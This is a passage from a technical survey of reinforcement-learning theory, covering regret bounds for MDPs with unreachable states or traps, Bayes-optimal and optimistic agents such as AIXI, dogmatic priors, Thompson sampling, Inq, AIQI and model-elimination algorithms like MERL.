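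UCRL2 fails on such problems. Suppose the agent has tried an action N times and never reached some state s′. The data are still consistent with a positive transition probability of order (log t)/N. UCRL2 also assumes that an unseen state gives the maximum reward. In its optimistic model, the agent can keep trying until it reaches s′ and then receive the maximum reward forever. The wait does not affect the long-run average, so the optimistic gain stays at the maximum however unlikely the transition becomes. Real rewards then have little influence on which policy the agent follows, and its regret grows linearly. Jaksch and colleagues recognized this weakness and suggested treating unseen transitions as impossible and adding separate exploration phases, which would add a large constant to the bound.

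TUCRL, the algorithm that Fruit and colleagues propose, limits this optimism without needing to know H. It divides the states into those the agent has visited and those it has not. For each action in a visited state, it keeps transitions to unvisited states in the model only while the agent has tried the action fewer than about

$$\sqrt{t/(SA)}$$

times. After that, it sets their probability to zero. With SA = 100, an action has to have been tried about 100 times by step one million, and about 1,000 times by step 100 million. Because the threshold rises, TUCRL periodically reopens transitions it had closed. If it simply ignored unvisited states, the agent could spend its life in one corner of the MDP and never find the better states next door.

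Truncation can remove a real transition from the model, so Fruit and colleagues have to show that the model remains optimistic. Let $D^C$ be the diameter of the part of the MDP the agent can reach. If the agent has tried every action in the visited states often enough, the probability of any move to an unvisited state is below $1/D^C$ per step. If an unvisited state were reachable, some policy would get there within $D^C$ steps on average, which would require a higher probability. So the agent has already visited every state it can reach. If some action has not been tried often enough, the model keeps its transitions to unvisited states and still predicts the maximum gain.

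The cost of the repeated tests is moderate. The agent takes insufficiently tried actions on at most about 2√(SAT) steps, or roughly 2 per cent of the first million when SA = 100. The regret of TUCRL is, with high probability, at most of order

$$D^{C}\sqrt{\Gamma^{C}S^{C}AT}\;+\;(D^{C})^{2}S^{3}A$$

up to logarithms, where $S^C$ is the number of reachable states and $\Gamma^C$ the largest number of possible next states for any action there. The second term covers an initial period in which regret may be linear. In simulations of the taxi problem with its unreachable states, UCRL's regret grew linearly while TUCRL learned successfully. An algorithm that knew a limit on the span did better still.

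### A safe starting point

The theorem in the TUCRL paper restricts the agent's starting state. In a weakly communicating MDP, the agent must start in the communicating part. In a multichain MDP, it must be able to return to its starting state from every state it can reach. The paper's abstract states the result more broadly, as efficient learning in "any finite Markov Decision Process" without prior knowledge.

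This assumption rules out a fatal step at any time, including the first, because it requires that the agent can return to the start from every state it can reach. Heaven or Hell violates it at the first step. TUCRL can handle multichain MDPs that contain traps, but only if the agent cannot reach them. Without the assumption, TUCRL would sooner or later enter any trap within reach, because it keeps retesting neglected actions.

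The condition is somewhat stricter than safety requires. It fails when an agent starts in a corridor it can never re-enter, even if the corridor leads to a communicating MDP. Fruit and colleagues leave this case open.

### When logarithmic regret is impossible

In communicating MDPs, UCRL2's regret eventually grows only logarithmically with T, with constants that depend on the MDP, but TUCRL's regret keeps growing like √T when some states are unreachable. Fruit and colleagues prove that any algorithm without prior knowledge of the span faces a trade-off in this setting.

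Their example has two states, x and y, and the agent starts in x. One action keeps the agent in x and gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives no reward and leads with probability ε to y, where the agent can get a reward of 1 at every step. The agent knows all this except the value of ε. If ε is positive, the agent should keep trying to reach y, however long that takes, because the long-run average reward is then 1. If ε is zero, each attempt loses the reward of 1/2 that the agent would have received by staying in x.

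The theorem concerns two properties an algorithm might have:

- For every positive ε, its expected regret falls below T/6 after a number of steps that is polynomial in 1/ε, and stays below it.
- For ε = 0, its expected regret is eventually at most a constant times a power of log T.

No algorithm can have both, even if it knows T in advance. Suppose ε is zero and the agent makes only 50 attempts in a million steps, which adds 25 to its regret. If ε were instead 1/1,000, the same agent would have a 95 per cent chance of never reaching y, and if it never reached y, its regret would be at least 500,000. To satisfy the first property, the agent must guard against smaller values of ε as T grows, so its number of attempts must grow like a power of T. If the polynomial in 1/ε is quadratic, as it is for TUCRL, the agent needs on the order of √T attempts.

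An algorithm that guarantees logarithmic regret when ε = 0 may have linear regret for a time that grows exponentially with a power of the diameter. Fruit and colleagues give up logarithmic regret, which seems right, since a guarantee that takes effect only after an exponentially long time is of little use. An agent that knows H can avoid this choice by stopping once it has ruled out every ε above 1/H. It will then fail if ε is positive but smaller than 1/H, so the promised H must be correct.

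### The exact cost of exploration in communicating MDPs

For communicating MDPs, researchers have now found the best possible logarithmic rate. Boone and Maillard proved the lower bound in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025). Earlier general lower bounds of this kind had required ergodic MDPs. Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, then gave an algorithm whose expected regret matches it,

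$$K(M)\log T+o(\log T),$$

for every communicating MDP M.

The constant K(M) reflects the reward an agent must lose to rule out what Boone calls confusing models. These are MDPs that match M on every state-action pair an optimal policy keeps using, but have different optimal policies. The agent collects no evidence against them while it acts optimally, so it must sometimes take suboptimal actions. K(M) comes from choosing how often to visit each pair so that the agent gathers enough evidence against every confusing model with the least loss of reward. K(M) is difficult to estimate from data because it is discontinuous, so a small error in the estimated MDP can change it by a large amount.

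Boone's result does not conflict with the impossibility theorem, because it assumes a finite diameter, which excludes ε = 0, and does not limit how long the agent may take to reach the logarithmic phase. The method also requires a finite diameter, since the agent has to take suboptimal actions repeatedly and return each time. In Heaven or Hell, the confusing model is the one where the other door is good, and an agent can rule it out only by walking through a door.

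Researchers have made less progress on the multichain case. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* improves regret bounds for constrained MDPs, where the agent must also keep some quantity within a limit. Its method depends on finding a policy under which the agent settles into a single closed set of states, and a multichain MDP may have no such policy. Plaut and colleagues prove sublinear regret for multichain MDPs, but their agent can ask a mentor for help.

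### Learning from a simulator

Another way to deal with traps is to let the agent learn in a simulator, where its mistakes lose no reward. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, call low regret "trivially impossible" for an agent learning online in a general MDP, because it may get trapped. They instead let the learner repeatedly pick any state and action in a simulator and observe a random next state. "Sample complexity" here means the number of such draws needed to find a policy whose gain is within ε of the best from every state.

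Traps still make learning harder, as a three-state example shows. In the first state, a safe action leads to a state that gives a reward of 0.5 forever. A risky action gives a reward of 1 and usually leaves the agent where it is, but with probability 1/1,000 it leads to a trap, a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. An agent that keeps taking the risky action will almost surely end up in the trap, so the safe action is better in the long run. The learner needs to sample the risky action about a thousand times before it is likely to see the transition to the trap. In the simulator, it can then restart from the first state, but an agent that discovered the trap in the real environment would be stuck there.

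The span does not register this difficulty. In the example it is 0, because the bias measures only deviations from each state's own long-run average, and the difference between Heaven and Hell is a difference in the averages themselves. Zurek and Chen therefore introduce a second parameter, B, an upper limit on the expected time that any fixed policy spends in states it will eventually leave for good. Here B is 1,000. They prove that a number of draws of order

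$$SA\,\frac{B+\mathrm{sp}(h^{*})}{\varepsilon^{2}}$$

is sufficient, up to logarithms, and that this is the best possible rate in the worst case. For weakly communicating MDPs, the term B disappears.

The learner draws equally often from every state-action pair, builds an empirical MDP from the results, and solves it with a discount factor close to 1. It needs upper bounds on B and the span to choose the discount factor and the number of draws, but it cannot reliably obtain them from the simulator. For any number of draws, Zurek and Chen construct two MDPs that the learner cannot reliably tell apart, one with a span of 1 and the other with an arbitrarily large span. The learner therefore needs the bounds in advance, much as REGAL.C needs H, even though exploring in a simulator is safe.

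The safe action is optimal only if the discount factor is close to 1, which also affects the error counts of the 1990s and 2000s. With γ = 0.99, repeating the risky action is worth about 91, while the safe action is worth about 50. An agent that knew the whole MDP and maximised discounted reward would therefore take the risky action until it fell into the trap, without making a single error by Kakade's definition. The safe action becomes better only when the effective horizon reaches about 1,000 steps, the expected time to disaster in this example.

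## Asymptotic optimality in general environments, 2002 to 2026

Regret bounds for MDPs depend on the numbers of states and actions and on travel times between states. An environment that responds to the whole past may have no such numbers. The first guarantees for such environments gave no rates and required only that the agent's performance converge to the best possible. Much of the work since 2002 has been on which agents achieve even this convergence.

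### The Bayes mixture

Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, took a Bayesian approach. The agent starts with a finite or countable class of environments and gives each environment ν a positive prior weight $w_\nu$, with all the weights adding up to 1. The mixture

$$\xi=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu$$

averages the predictions of all the environments in the class, and Bayes' rule shifts weight towards those that have predicted well so far. The Bayes-optimal policy $\pi_\xi$ maximises expected reward as if ξ were the true environment.

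Hutter proved that this policy does well whenever some policy can. Let V stand for the expected total reward over m steps, without discounting, and suppose that some policy $\tilde\pi$ comes within Δ of the optimum in every environment of the class. For the true environment μ,

$$w_\mu\left(V^{*}_{\mu}-V^{\pi_\xi}_{\mu}\right)\leq\sum_\nu w_\nu\left(V^{*}_{\nu}-V^{\pi_\xi}_{\nu}\right)\leq\sum_\nu w_\nu\left(V^{*}_{\nu}-V^{\tilde\pi}_{\nu}\right)\leq\Delta .$$

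The first step only adds non-negative terms. The second holds because $\pi_\xi$ maximises the weighted average of the values, so no other policy has a smaller weighted average loss. With a hundred equally likely environments, the Bayes agent therefore loses at most a hundred times the most that $\tilde\pi$ loses in any of them. If $\tilde\pi$'s loss per step vanishes as m grows, so does the Bayes agent's. Hutter calls such policies self-optimising.

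For MDPs in which some policy visits every state infinitely often, a crude $\tilde\pi$ is enough. It acts at random for about m^(2/3) steps, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the policy that is optimal for those estimates. In a run of a million steps, the random phase takes 10,000 steps, so it loses at most 1 per cent of the attainable reward, and the estimates have an error of the same order. The loss per step shrinks like m^(−1/3), and the Bayes agent achieves the same rate if the class is finite. In Heaven or Hell, by contrast, every policy loses at least half the reward in one of the two environments, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

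A second version of the theorem concerns discounted rewards from the present history onwards. Its proof is the same, except that it uses posterior weights instead of prior weights and also shows that the posterior weight of the true environment almost surely stays bounded away from zero. Heaven or Hell satisfies this version trivially, so Hutter's two versions differ in the same way as regret and the error count.

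The second version has the demanding condition that a policy taking over from the Bayes agent at step k must be nearly optimal from then on in every environment of the class, whatever the Bayes agent has explored. Since the Bayes agent's history is hard to predict, one usually has to prove the condition for all histories. In the MDPs above, the new policy can meet it by exploring at random for a while, provided that the effective horizon grows without limit, as it does with reward weights of 1/k², and the random phase takes up a vanishing share of it. Under geometric discounting, the new policy would lose a fixed share of the value each time it took over.

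### Environments that forgive mistakes quickly

Hutter's theorem leaves open which classes admit a self-optimising policy. Ryabko and Hutter found a sufficient condition that they call value-stability, again for average reward. It strengthens their notion of recoverability by limiting how long recovery may take.

Imagine two agents that both know the environment from step k onwards. One has played optimally from the beginning, and the other has spent its first k steps on arbitrary actions. In a value-stable environment, the second agent can keep up with the first from then on except for a loss d(k) that grows more slowly than k. Formally, for every ε > 0 and every history there is a policy p with

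$$P\left(r^{\nu}_{k..k+n}-r^{p\nu}_{k..k+n}>d(k,\varepsilon)+n\varepsilon \;\middle|\; h_{<k}\right)\leq\varphi(n,\varepsilon),$$

where the two sums are the rewards of the first and the second agent over the next n steps, and φ is small enough for its sum over all n to be finite. A loss of √k would be acceptable: after a million bad steps, the agent may fall another 1,000 rewards behind. The ladder fails the condition, because coming down takes as long as climbing up. With a pole that takes the agent from any rung to the ground in one step, it becomes value-stable, although it still has infinitely many states.

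Every countable class of value-stable environments has a self-optimising policy. In the deterministic case, the agent acts optimally for the first environment on its list that the data have not yet refuted. From time to time, it picks another environment in which it could achieve a higher average reward and acts as if that one were true, until it either nearly achieves that average or the data refute the environment. A failed test can leave the agent in a bad position, but value-stability keeps the loss small relative to the time elapsed.

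The requirement that d(k) grow more slowly than k cannot simply be dropped. Ryabko and Hutter describe a class of environments with two actions, a and b, where a always gives a reward of 1. In one environment, b never gives a reward. In each of the others, b gives 2 after the agent has chosen b more times in a row than it has chosen a in total, provided it has chosen a at least some minimum number of times. This minimum differs between environments. The agent can recover from any mistake by losing about k in reward. But to find the bonus wherever one exists, it must repeatedly choose b more times in a row than it has chosen a in total. If b never gives a reward, more than half of the agent's steps by the end of each such run have earned nothing, so its average reward repeatedly falls below 1/2, while an agent that always chooses a averages 1.

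Ryabko and Hutter also consider environments where mistakes can be permanent. For these, they replace the optimum with a worst-case benchmark, the best average reward the agent can still be certain of attaining after any finite sequence of actions. For suitable classes of environments, a single policy attains this benchmark in every environment in the class. When there are traps, this benchmark is as weak as Kearns and Singh's comparison from the worst starting state.

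### Why a Bayes-optimal agent may stop exploring

The best-known Bayes-optimal agent is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. Its environment class contains all computable environments, and its prior gives more weight to those that shorter programs can describe. Hutter conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally, at least on average over time, in all of them. Orseau refuted this in 2010. According to the summary of the result in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior has this property for all computable stochastic environments, and the key step in the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

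A small example shows how an agent can decide against exploring and never revise the decision. An agent has a job that pays 0.5 per step. It can instead pull a lever that pays either 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull. Let p be its prior probability that the lever is good, and let γ = 0.99. Keeping the job forever is worth 50. Trying the lever once is worth 100 if the lever is good and 49.5 if it is bad, because the agent then returns to its job one step later. The Bayes-optimal agent tries the lever only if

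$$100p+49.5(1-p)>50,$$

or p greater than about 1 per cent. If p is 0.5 per cent, it keeps the job. The job tells it nothing about the lever, so p is the same at the next step and so is the decision. If the lever is in fact good, the agent's value is 50 below the optimum at every step of an infinite life, which gives it infinitely many errors and linear regret, although nothing irreversible ever happens.

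Another policy, which pulls the lever at step 1 and then keeps whichever action is better, converges to the optimum in both environments. This does not contradict Hutter's theorem, whose condition concerns the Bayes agent's history. A policy that takes over from the Bayes agent after a thousand steps must either leave the lever untried or give up half a reward to test it, and under geometric discounting neither choice brings it arbitrarily close to the optimum in both environments. A growing horizon would solve the problem, since the Bayes agent pulls the lever when p exceeds roughly one divided by the horizon. With p = 0.5 per cent, it would pull the lever once its horizon exceeded about 200 steps.

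### The dogmatic prior

No horizon is long enough to help the agent that Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed. Take any computable policy π, however poor, and any mixture ξ over the computable environments. (Technically the class is slightly larger, so that it contains ξ itself.) Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, ν gives reward 0 forever. They then form a new mixture

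$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi ,$$

which still gives positive weight to every environment in the class. With values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that is Bayes-optimal for ξ′ follows π for as long as ξ predicts a value above ε for doing so.

The proof compares the agent's expected value from following π with its expected value from deviating. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights of 1 to ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent assigns a probability of about 99 per cent to deviation leading to Hell. The expected value of deviating is therefore at most ε/(1+ε), or 0.0099, even if the best possible rewards would follow in the remaining 1 per cent of cases. The value of following π is more than 0.01. If π is to keep a job that gives a reward of 0.02 per step, the agent keeps the job forever, whatever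 reward the lever gives. A longer horizon raises the possible gain from the lever and the predicted loss from Hell equally.

Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior. The dogmatic agent never goes near the trap it expects, which does not exist in most environments. It may have a higher error count than any reckless agent, because it can be far from optimal at every step. But if the trap is real, the agent is right to avoid it. The agent cannot distinguish the two cases using data from its own life, and an experiment that could distinguish them would ruin the agent if the trap is real.

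In sequence prediction, a poor choice of universal prior causes only a limited number of extra errors. The predictor sees the correct answer at every step, whatever it guessed, so the influence of the prior wears off. An agent, however, sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter also show that for an agent with a finite lifetime, some universal prior makes all policies equally good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the dogmatic prior to classes that do not contain the mixture itself, by pairing each environment with a copy that punishes deviation from π.

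Besides his self-optimisation result, Hutter had proved that the Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments, so Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from an agent that never learns. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still gives the dogmatic prior as its main example of how AIXI can fail, and names additional exploration, such as Thompson sampling, as a remedy.

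### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any agent, Bayesian or not, could succeed in all computable environments. They defined two standards, each of which must hold in every environment of the class. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between the optimal value and its own value goes to zero, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over the first n steps goes to zero as n grows. Values are again between 0 and 1. A weakly optimal agent may make serious mistakes forever if the fraction of steps they take up goes to zero. For example, the agent that pulls a bad slot machine at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on meets the weak standard but not the strong one.

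Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved that if the discount function is computable, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable deterministic environments. For each policy, the proof constructs an environment in which that policy is not strongly asymptotically optimal. In the first environment, the action "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays 0. With γ = 0.99, a run of 29 downs carries about a quarter of the total discount weight, so the agent's value at the start of the run is at most 3/8, against an optimum of 1/2. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent therefore begins no such runs after some step T.

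The second environment is identical until step T. From then on, 29 downs in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every further down. The agent never plays such a run after T, so it sees the same rewards as in the first environment and behaves the same way. Its value stays at or below 1/2, while a policy that plays down from any point onwards has a value of about 3/4, so the gap of 1/4 never closes. The agent has to stop making long experiments to be optimal in the first environment, and stopping makes it miss the reward in the second.

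No computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal across all computable environments. Given a program for the policy, one can write an environment that computes the agent's next action and gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The agent then receives 0 at every step, while the optimum is 1. This environment is computable because the policy is.

For some discount functions, no policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)), the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, so an experiment one horizon long that starts at step t may last until step 2t. If the agent repeats such experiments forever, it spends a fixed fraction of its life with a reduced value, and its average gap from the optimal value does not vanish. If it stops, it may miss a reward available only through such an experiment. Under geometric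 discounting, where the horizon is constant, Lattimore and Hutter constructed an uncomputable agent that is weakly optimal. It follows a simple hypothesis consistent with its data, but takes bursts of random actions that become rarer over time.

An agent in an inescapable hell still counts as optimal under both standards. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as unavoidable for learning in environments without ergodicity.

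### Optimism

Leike and colleagues list two known ways to repair a Bayes-optimal agent, adding an exploration component and using optimism. Sunehag and Hutter developed the optimistic agents in papers from 2012 and 2015. For a finite class of deterministic environments, the idea is the same as in UCRL2. Among all environments that agree with the history so far, the agent picks the one with the highest optimal value and follows its optimal policy until an observation contradicts that environment, then picks again.

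Each contradiction eliminates at least one environment, and the true one is never eliminated. A class of N environments therefore allows at most N−1 contradictions. After the last one, all observations match the chosen environment's predictions, so the agent receives the predicted value. This value is at least as high as the true optimum because the true environment was among the candidates, so the agent is optimal from then on. In stochastic environments, a single observation rarely rules out an environment, so the agent instead discards environments under which its history has become much less probable than under the others.

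The optimistic agent pulls the lever at step 1, however small the prior probability of success, because it considers only whether success is possible. It walks through an unknown door for the same reason. Optimism also depends on the class being finite. Suppose that for every possible T, the class contains an environment with a late bonus. After each failed run of downs, infinitely many environments remain in which the next run earns a reward of 1, so the agent plays down forever, even if only up is ever rewarded.

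### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which Thompson proposed for slot machines in 1933, is a randomised method that also works for infinite classes. Leike and colleagues analysed a version for any countable class of stochastic environments. The agent draws an environment with probability equal to its posterior weight and follows that environment's optimal policy for one effective horizon before drawing again. With a 0.5 per cent prior for the good lever, the agent picks the good-lever environment once in 200 draws on average. If each draw lasts about 460 steps, which covers 99 per cent of the discount weight at γ = 0.99, the agent tries the lever after about 90,000 steps.

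A dogmatic prior slows this agent's exploration but cannot stop it, because some environment without the imagined Hell always keeps a positive weight. If Hell is real, continued exploration leads the agent into it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) examines this danger for asymptotically optimal agents in general.

Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between the optimal value and the agent's value goes to zero in every environment of the class. They call this asymptotic optimality in mean. Suppose an environment ρ keeps a noticeable posterior weight. The agent then keeps drawing ρ and following its optimal policy. If ρ were wrong about the results of that policy, the agent would sooner or later collect evidence against it, and ρ would lose its weight. The same holds for the optimal policy of the true environment μ, which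 the agent also keeps drawing. Hence ρ and μ roughly agree about both policies, and

$$V^{*}_{\mu}\approx V^{\pi^{*}_{\mu}}_{\rho}\leq V^{*}_{\rho}\approx V^{\pi^{*}_{\rho}}_{\mu}.$$

Whichever environment the agent draws, its optimal policy is nearly optimal in the true one.

Convergence in mean allows an agent to keep making serious mistakes forever if their probability goes to zero. Leike and colleagues give an example in which Thompson sampling does this. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other starts a two-step detour that gives no reward, but in each alternative environment a better reward becomes available behind the detour after some late time step. The agent keeps drawing such alternatives, and because it commits for a whole horizon, it takes the second step of the detour even though turning back would be better. For γ = 0.99, it loses about half a unit of reward each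 time, and this happens infinitely often with probability 1. Thompson sampling is therefore not strongly asymptotically optimal, and it makes infinitely many errors for any ε below 0.49 on the unrescaled values used for error counts.

#### From convergence to regret

Leike and colleagues also proved that an agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps if the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean and the environment is recoverable in the 2016 sense. The theorem also requires that the discount weights be positive and decreasing, and that the horizon grow more slowly than time.

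An asymptotically optimal agent eventually does nearly as well as is still possible given its history, and in a recoverable environment this is nearly as well as if it had acted optimally from the start. For large t, its expected value at step t is therefore nearly as high as that of any other policy followed from the start. A lemma converts this comparison of discounted values into one of total undiscounted rewards. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in every countable class of environments, so its regret is sublinear in every recoverable environment in such a class.

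Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment can have linear regret. For example, the risky action is optimal at γ = 0.99 but eventually leads to a trap.

Thompson sampling can also lose far more reward than the Bayes-optimal agent in the short run. In another example from Leike and colleagues, one slot machine is known to pay 1−ε. Exactly one of n others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With n = 100 and ε = 0.005, the Bayes-optimal agent plays the known machine and loses 0.5 over 100 steps compared with always playing the best machine. Thompson sampling tries about 50 machines on average before it finds the best one, and loses about 50. The Bayes-optimal agent loses 0.005 per step, so it takes about 10,000 steps to lose as much. Not exploring can therefore be sensible for a long time, even though the Bayes-optimal agent never reaches the optimum.

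The theorems give no rates of convergence. Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible for classes this large. BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with separate exploration phases, achieves weak asymptotic optimality in stochastic classes if the horizon grows more slowly than time.

### Inq

The 2011 impossibility theorem for the strong standard applies only to deterministic policies, and a randomised agent can avoid the argument behind it. Suppose the agent plays down with probability $t^{-1/29}$ at each step t, independently of its earlier choices. A run of 29 downs starting at step t then has a probability of about 1/t. These probabilities sum to infinity, so the agent almost surely never stops playing such runs and will find the late bonus, whatever T is. The probability of playing down still tends to zero, so the agent's value in the first environment converges to 1/2. But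 convergence is extremely slow. The agent still plays down 62 per cent of the time at step one million, and the figure falls to 10 per cent only at step 10²⁹.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, showed that a randomised agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments, provided its effective horizon stays bounded. Until then, it was not known whether any agent could do this. Their agent, Inq (short for "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner"), is more likely to explore when it expects exploring to remove more of its uncertainty about the environment.

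Under Inq's exploration rule, an agent that starts with a finite amount of uncertainty cannot expect to remove more than that over its lifetime, so its exploration must eventually fade, but only once experiments have little left to reveal. The Bayes-optimal agent, by contrast, stops exploring when it expects an experiment to lose more reward than it gains, which can happen while it is still ignorant of something important. Inq ignores that loss when it decides how often to explore, so it is inclined to open an unknown door even if it strongly suspects a trap.

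### A model-free universal agent

All of these agents reason about candidate environments. Most practical reinforcement learning is instead model-free, meaning that the agent learns how much reward to expect from each action without modelling what causes the reward. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, proved the first optimality result for a model-free agent in general environments. Their agent, AIQI, predicts its return for each available action, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards over the next H steps. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small fixed probability τ it picks an action at random.

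The agent learns to predict by Bayesian inference over a class of possible predictors. It observes the return from an action only H steps later, so AIQI uses N separate predictors in rotation, with N at least H. Each predictor then receives the outcome of its last prediction before making the next.

Kim and Lee proved that, for any ε > 0, AIQI's parameters can be chosen so that the gap between the optimal value and AIQI's value almost surely eventually stays at or below ε. This is slightly weaker than strong asymptotic optimality, because constant random exploration prevents the gap from reaching zero. With two actions, values between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, their conditions require τ to be at most 0.0001 and N to be at least about 1,300.

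The main assumption, called a "grain of truth", is that the class of predictors contains the true distribution of the agent's own returns. These returns depend on the agent's actions, which depend on its predictors, so the condition refers to itself. One known solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Kim and Lee work with geometric discounting and extend their results to faster-decaying weights, but not to the growing horizons that the regret theorem for Thompson sampling mostly relies on.

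AIQI also lacks the self-optimising property that Hutter proved for the Bayes-optimal agent in 2002. If AIQI takes over a history that another policy produced, it can learn how much reward follows each action when that policy continues, which may differ from what AIQI could achieve itself. Kim and Lee construct a class of environments in which a self-optimising policy exists but AIQI stays more than ε below the optimum when it learns from such a history.

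AIQI has little protection from traps because it never stops exploring. In a room with a safe action and a door to Hell, with τ = 1/10,000, it walks through the door at random after 20,000 steps on average, even after it has learned to predict a return of 0 for doing so. This risk reduces value only slightly at any one time, because AIQI will probably not go through the door in the next few hundred steps. It satisfies the theorem both before and after it enters Hell.

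The theorem guarantees that the gap stays within ε after some step, but that step depends on the history and has no stated upper bound. The proof is far from supplying a useful bound. To rule out better plans that the agent has hardly ever tried, it multiplies the prediction error by 2/τ for each step of a plan several hundred steps long. With the parameters above, the error must fall below 10⁻¹⁶⁰⁰ before the guarantee takes effect.

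## The first error bound for arbitrary environments, 2013

None of these convergence results limits how many mistakes an agent makes along the way. Lattimore and colleagues obtained such a limit by assuming that the agent knows more at the start. It has a list of N fully specified environments and knows that one of them is the true one, but not which. The number of errors then has a finite bound, no matter how the environments depend on the past or what traps they contain.

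If all N environments on the list are deterministic, a bound follows almost directly from Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent. Observations contradict its chosen environment at most N−1 times, and it can act badly only when a contradiction will occur within roughly one effective horizon, so the number of errors is at most about N−1 times the effective horizon. In stochastic environments, the agent has to collect statistics instead. This approach had appeared in two earlier papers on simpler problems.

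### Eliminating models

In 2008, Dyagilev, Mannor and Shimkin, in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Models*, studied an agent that knows its environment is one of N given MDPs. Their motivating example is a system of five queues that each hold up to 100 customers. The system has about 100⁵, or ten billion, joint states, too many to learn about one at a time. But if customers arrive at and leave each queue at fixed average rates, those ten rates describe the whole system, and the agent can learn about them in any state.

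Their algorithm, PEL ("Parameter Elimination"), compares the probabilities that the MDPs assign to the observed history. It removes an MDP when another assigns the history a probability more than 3(N−1)/δ times as high, where N is the number of MDPs and δ is the permitted probability of failure. With ten MDPs and δ = 0.05, the required ratio is 540. An MDP that assigns the history a probability of zero is removed immediately. In each state, the agent finds the remaining MDP with the highest optimal value for that state and takes that MDP's optimal action.

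With rewards between 0 and 1, PEL makes at most about

$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^{3}(1-\gamma)^{6}}$$

errors, up to constants and logarithms. The numbers of states and actions do not appear. The proof resembles the one for R-max, but with evidence in place of visits. Whenever the agent is not ε-optimal, it has at least a certain chance of soon reaching a state-action pair where its optimistic prediction is noticeably wrong. Each such visit adds evidence against at least one wrong MDP, and there are only N−1 of them to eliminate.

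A longer version from 2010, *Reinforcement Learning with Polynomial Learning Rate in Parameterized Models*, adds simulations of a queueing system. A correct list of candidates helped PEL make about 70 times fewer mistakes there than RTDP-IE, an algorithm with no prior knowledge of the model.

*The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem* (Diuk, Li and Leffler, 2009) removed the Markov states, but it also removed the actions. Each morning, a learner new to a town hears k meteorologists announce the chance of rain. One of them always gives the correct probability. The learner must either state the probability to within ε or say that it does not know, in which case it sees whether it rains. The aim is to limit how often it says it does not know.

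The learner adds up each meteorologist's squared errors across different days. It cannot estimate the chance of rain under given conditions by counting rainy days, because the same conditions may never recur. If the true chance is 50 per cent, a forecast of 50 per cent has an expected squared error of 0.25, and a forecast of 70 per cent has an expected squared error of 0.29. The correct meteorologist therefore has the smallest error on average, whatever the weather conditions were. When two meteorologists' forecasts differ noticeably, the learner adds that day's errors to running totals for the pair, and after enough such days it dismisses the one with the larger total. It makes at most on the order of (k/ε²) log(k/δ) admissions.

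*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) describes this as the case γ = 0 of the general problem, in which only the next step matters. With a longer horizon, the agent has to predict the results of whole policies. To find out which predictions about a policy were right, it has to try that policy, and the trial may have permanent consequences.

### How MERL works

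The algorithm of Lattimore and colleagues is called MERL, for "Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning". Its inputs are the list of environments, the accuracy ε and the failure probability δ. MERL looks ahead

$$d=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{8}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$$

steps, which is far enough that all later rewards together are worth at most ε/8. Whenever the agent is free to choose what to do next, it goes through these steps:

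1. Take the optimal policy of each surviving environment and calculate its expected return over d steps in every surviving environment. Select the policy π for which the highest and lowest of these predictions are furthest apart. Let $\bar\nu$ be the environment with the highest prediction, $\underline\nu$ the one with the lowest, and Δ the gap between them.
2. If Δ is at most ε/4, exploit. Take one action from the optimal policy of the first surviving environment on the list and go back to step 1.
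3. If Δ is larger than ε/4, explore. Follow π for d steps and record the discounted return R.
4. Add a prediction error to the record of each of the two environments:

$$X(\bar\nu)=(1-\gamma)\left(V^{\pi}_{\bar\nu}-R\right),\qquad X(\underline\nu)=(1-\gamma)\left(R-V^{\pi}_{\underline\nu}\right).$$

5. Remove an environment if its E recorded errors add up to at least

$$\sqrt{2E\log(E/\delta_1)},$$

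where δ₁ is a small fraction of δ.

An error is positive, and counts against the environment, when the return is lower than a high prediction or higher than a low one. As long as the true environment is still on the list, the true expected return lies between the two predictions, so neither error is negative on average. Because the predictions are Δ apart, at least one differs from the true expected return by Δ/2 or more.

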